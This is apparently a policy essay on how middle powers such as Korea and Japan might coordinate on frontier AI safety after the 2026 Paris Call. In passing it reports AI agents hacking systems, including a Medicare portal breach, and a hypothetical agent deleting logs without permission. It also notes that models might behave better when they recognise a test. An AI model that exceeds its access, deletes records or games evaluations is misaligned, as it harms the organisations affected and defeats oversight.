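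Governments returned to the subject of AI safety in the autumn, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. The UN Security Council met on AI on 23 September. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers discussed the security of frontier AI, and the chair's statement included a high-level expert group as an option, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Japan took part as a member, but South Korea does not belong to the G7.

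### What the Paris Call promises

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a larger meeting on 9 November. About 50 people took part in Paris or by video, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published in full as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

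The governments and companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models for loss of control and for misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository. An official in Oslo could then compare models tested in London and Ottawa. Nobody can make such a comparison with K-AISI's joint test with Singapore, because the models in it are anonymous.

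Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to put in place ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. This promise covers models that a company has not yet offered to anyone, which Korea's AI Basic Act may not cover. The promise to support outside testing is much weaker. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already shares models with the UK's institute may not have to do anything new.

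The signatories' most strongly worded commitment is to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. If Japan passes its bill on highly capable AI, its ministers could remind OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft of this commitment. But the commitment adds little until a government has written a worthwhile standard.

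The signatories recognised the value of sharing information about serious cyberattacks, failures of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Precursor signals would include near misses, which Google and the Business Software Alliance had wanted to keep out of national reporting rules. However, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments promised more firmly to give whistleblowers a confidential way to report systemic risks without retaliation.

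CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The text contains no shared limit on risk and no deadline. The lack of a deadline may matter more, because watchdogs could name the companies that missed the Seoul deadline but have no date to check companies against under the Paris Call.

### Who signed

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Canadian list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but neither list includes South Korea.

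Japan's position is uncertain. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not signed. The Canadian page seems to reproduce an earlier draft, because it omits "verification" from a list of urgent tasks, while the Dutch text and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include it. The Canadian page also lists the Call as open to new endorsements. Japan probably joined after the first list came out, and early news reports missed it.

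The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Canadian list includes. The other nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

Takaichi supported the meeting's purpose, saying that advanced AI was creating new dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to deal with them together. She also said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

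The Korean government does not appear to have explained its absence. Bad relations with France are an unlikely reason, since Lee had made a state visit to Paris two months earlier, where the two countries adopted 16 documents on subjects including AI (Financial News, *South Korea and France Sign 16 Cooperation Documents During Summit*, 2026). Two speculative explanations are that Korea may have wanted to avoid a text without American support, or may have disliked the timing, soon after its ministers had rejected calls to slow down. Korea is missing from the list even though the Call names the Seoul commitments, which were signed in Korea, as part of its groundwork.

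On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A UN process would include Korea and many poorer countries, which France might not invite to its own talks. It would also need the participation of the United States and China, neither of which had joined a much weaker text two weeks earlier.

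### The case for giving up on frontier rules

Anton Leicht argues, according to Schwab and colleagues, that middle powers' attempts to restrain frontier development through domestic law were always marginal and now do harm. Even the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act and would find it politically difficult to enforce the Act against American developers. No international text can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Earlier technology rules could spread abroad with little political attention, but AI now gets a great deal of it.

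Leicht wants these states to govern how people use AI instead. For example, a Korean regulator could require a hospital to test an AI system on its own records before relying on it, and to keep a doctor responsible for the result. Korea has full authority over the hospital and does not need the agreement of the developer in California.

The events of 2026 mostly support Leicht's view that outsiders can do little. The United States got Anthropic to change a model's safeguards in less than three weeks, while Korea had not publicly applied its frontier provision to any model by the end of November. There is less evidence that foreign rules do harm. No frontier developer seems to have left Korea or Japan because of a safety rule, but neither country has enforced one, so this is weak evidence of what enforcement would do.

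His alternative also doesn't cover harm from AI that a country's own institutions haven't deployed. In June, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal without any Australian hospital or agency having to deploy it first. Rules on deployment would not have stopped it, nor would they stop a criminal abroad from using a model to attack a Korean bank. Middle powers need such rules for the AI their own institutions use, but the most severe risks can come from outside those institutions.

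### When one market can set the standard

Some writers disagree with Leicht and argue that a market with strict rules can still change models everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda as arguing that one safe model for the whole world is cheaper than a separate version for each market. They also cite Christoph, who takes a middle position, that usually only the paperwork has to differ. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models because safety rules may eventually require changes to the models themselves, but only if the EU specifies those changes early enough.

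The timing of a rule matters because a developer makes its most expensive decisions before training. If the rule comes after the model is finished, the developer will look for a cheaper remedy, such as a filter that blocks certain requests.

A filter is an intermediate case between paperwork and a change to the model. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June was a separate system that monitored conversations, so the company could presumably have used it only in some countries. Instead, it released the altered product worldwide. This only weakly supports Iradukunda's view that companies prefer a single version, because the pressure came from Washington, which could block all foreign sales and had no reason to accept weaker safeguards on exports.

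### An illustration: when a developer leaves

A simple rule for comparing these positions is that a developer complies when its profit from a market is larger than the cost of complying, and otherwise leaves. The following numbers are invented. A developer makes a yearly profit of $200 million in Korea, $400 million in Japan and $150 million in each of six other countries. Producing the documents that one country requires costs $10 million a year. Removing a dangerous ability from the model costs $900 million a year, including sales lost elsewhere because the model is less useful.

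| Requirement | Profit at stake ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea asks for documents | 200 | 10 | Complies |
| Korea asks for the change | 200 | 900 | Leaves Korea |
| Korea and Japan ask for the same change | 600 | 900 | Leaves both |
| All eight ask for the same change | 1,500 | 900 | Complies |
| Two groups of four ask for different changes | 650 and 850 | 900 for each change | Leaves all eight |

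Korea acting alone can get documents from a developer but not a safer model. Eight countries acting together can get the safer model if they all ask for the same change, and customers everywhere receive it if the developer keeps to one version. If Korea and three of the smaller countries want one change while Japan and the other three want another, neither group is worth the expense to the developer, and all eight lose the product.

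The group is also fragile. If Japan dropped out, the other seven would still be worth $1.1 billion, enough to justify the change. If two of the smaller countries followed, only $800 million would remain and the developer would leave. The developer would therefore have good reason to offer Japan and a few others a favourable deal if they abandoned the rule.

Suppose the developer could satisfy Korea with a local filter for $50 million. It would do so because the Korean market is worth four times that to it. Korean users would get a safer product, but an attacker in another country could still use the unfiltered model against Korea.

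If the eight countries required a month of testing before release, the delay would cost the developer at most $125 million, the monthly revenue from all eight. The developer would accept the delay and stay in those markets, but it might start selling in the United States on the original date. The testers would then have a month to warn their own banks and ministries about a model that attackers could already buy.

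Miailhe expects developers to comply because Korea, the EU, the UK, India, Brazil and other large markets have billions of users. But a developer's incentive to comply depends on how much profit those users bring in, and many people in India and Brazil probably use free or cheap versions. The EU has more influence than one would expect from its number of users. If a developer had already changed its model for Europe, complying with the same rule in Korea would cost almost nothing extra. A middle power may therefore gain more by copying a European requirement exactly than by writing a better one of its own.

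The calculation leaves out two things that favour the developer. A country that loses access to a leading model also loses the model's help in finding software flaws, so its government may back down before the developer does. The American government can also forbid a company to share a model with foreign testers, as it briefly did with Britain in September, and the company would have to obey however much profit it made in South Korea or Japan.

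### Certifying for rivals

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) proposes that "technological swing states" such as Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by checking AI systems, whatever the size of their markets. Even a model's developer cannot fully explain how it works, so governments have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure, which gives authority to whoever runs those checks. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims, Tran argues, a capable state that both trust could do it for them.

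Tran compares this with medicine. Drug regulators approve many medicines without fully understanding how they work, because they can rely on trials and on monitoring after sale. AI regulators could do something similar. But a drug regulator can keep a product off the market, which gives the company a reason to submit to the trial. An AI model, unlike a drug, might also recognise a trial and behave better during it.

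If the United States and China agreed not to deploy models above a certain level of cyberattack capability, a team from Korea and Singapore checking compliance would need access to each side's best models, the expertise to find abilities that a developer was hiding, and security strong enough to protect both countries' secrets. K-AISI's director hopes Korea will one day do such work but accepts that it is not ready.

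Korea may find it harder to gain trust as a certifier than to acquire the necessary skill. It depends on the United States for its defence and belongs to Pax Silica, so Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt its neutrality. Tran also describes delay and hedging as ways for middle powers to keep their options open. These tactics are sensible for a country caught between two larger ones, but rivals will look for a certifier whose commitments are clear.

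The theory is more convincing for smaller tasks. The UK, Singapore and others already compare test methods, and a company may accept a respected foreign certificate to reassure its customers. Tran's larger claim, that swing states can mediate between the two leaders, will remain untested until both leaders ask one to do so.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House are more pessimistic. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, they argue that companies hold the data on what their models can do, rivalry between states rules out binding commitments, and international institutions have no enforcement power. Wilkinson and colleagues expect coordination to become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

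The year's events fit part of this argument. Australia responded to the Medicare breach by proposing binding duties within months of learning about it. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) connects the Paris Call with agents that had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. But these events produced only a national bill, still in preparation, and a voluntary declaration. Either they were too small to count as the crisis Chatham House has in mind, or even alarming incidents lead to less coordination than its researchers expect.

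A crisis can also divide countries. In June, a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards led the United States to cut off every foreign user, including those in allied countries. After a more serious incident, Washington might well restrict access before consulting other governments, leaving middle powers short of information when they most need it.

Hodes, another contributor to Schwab and colleagues' review, expects slower progress through practice, as voluntary promises turn into shared assessments and then into standards that customers demand. The path from the Seoul commitments to the EU's code and California's SB 53 followed this pattern up to a point, but in both places legislators had to complete the process. Schwab and colleagues think middle powers cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories but can build the machinery such treaties would need, which is useful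 whether or not a crisis comes.

### Reports, tests and teams

Shared incident reporting is probably the easiest joint project to start. Suppose an AI agent deletes a log without permission at a hospital in Osaka, and the same agent does this at a telecoms company in Busan. Each incident looks minor, and neither government would know about the incident in the other country. A joint office that received both reports could see a pattern and ask the developer about it.

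Such an office would need a common definition of an incident, a secure channel, and rules on who may see a report before the developer has fixed the fault. It would also need national laws that require companies to report incidents, and few countries have them. Gomez and colleagues, whose comparison Schwab and colleagues cite, found gaps even in the stronger laws. Neither California's law nor the EU's has a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually, a general duty to report near misses, or a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

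Mutual recognition of tests means that each country accepts another's result as meeting its own rule. Anthropic's Japanese branch asked for this in November. Mutual recognition would lower the cost of complying, making developers less likely to leave a small market. The participating countries would need the same test, the same passing score and a way to check the testers. Most have not set any passing score. Developers might also take their models to the most lenient tester, so each country should keep the right to repeat a test.

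Joint evaluation teams would address the shortage of staff. If Japan doubles its institute's staff and Korea fills its planned posts, the two would have about 90 people, less than half as many as the UK institute has now. They could divide the work, with Korea examining agents and Japan examining robots, and ask a developer for access once instead of twice. A joint team would need a secure site, staff cleared by both governments, and a developer willing to hand over the model. It would probably also need American approval, which makes this the hardest of the three projects to carry out on unreleased models. The team could begin with models already on sale.

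### Who could lead

Joint projects need a government to organise them, and writers have proposed several governments for the role. *Japan and Canada Must Lead a New Coalition of Middle Powers* (2026), from the Centre for International Policy Studies, appeared in Ottawa two weeks before the Paris meeting. In London, Chatham House published *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* the same month. Taiwan News published a proposal for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to work together.

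| Lead | Main strength | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and Canada | G7 members with safety institutes; Japan led the Hiroshima Process | More testers, and binding reporting duties at home |
| United Kingdom | The largest public testing institute; coordinates the testing network | Access to models that Washington cannot easily interrupt |
| Korea | A binding law and a possible role in the Global Partnership on AI | A reason for other states to follow, and more testers |
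| Taiwan, Japan and Korea | Between them, most of the advanced chipmaking and memory | A channel that China cannot block |

The UK is the strongest candidate for technical work, because other institutes already learn from its methods. It also wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The UK will hold the G20 presidency that year and Korea is due to hold it in 2028, so the two could plan an agenda across both summits. The G20 would be a poor place to write strict rules, however, since the United States and China are both members and either could block them.

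Japan and Canada would have more trouble with testing but might find it easier to recruit other states. Japan already has partners. Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed in Tokyo on 28 October to start a high-level dialogue on AI, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention, and that none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Korea did not take part. A coalition that again left out most of those regions would have a weak claim to speak for middle powers.

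The plan in Taiwan News responds to competition among Taiwan, Japan and Korea, each of which keeps its safety rules light because it wants to become Asia's leading AI centre and fears that the others will undercut it. It would start with a yearly working-level dialogue through semi-official channels, since Japan and Korea have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Technical groups would then draft common standards and a way to report incidents across borders. Bilateral projects could later grow into something larger.

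Chip 4 is a warning for such cooperation. The United States proposed this semiconductor grouping in 2022 with the same three partners, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but it achieved little because of tensions among its members and pressure from China. Quietly exchanging incident reports would attract less pressure. It could also help the three governments trust each other's safeguards, although their light rules have little effect on what OpenAI or Google does.

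Any of these groups could start at Japan's planned summit. The Paris Call already contains enough principles, so the hosts could focus on asking its signatories to put their first comparable test results in the promised repository by a set date. The hosts could then publish the names of those that had not.
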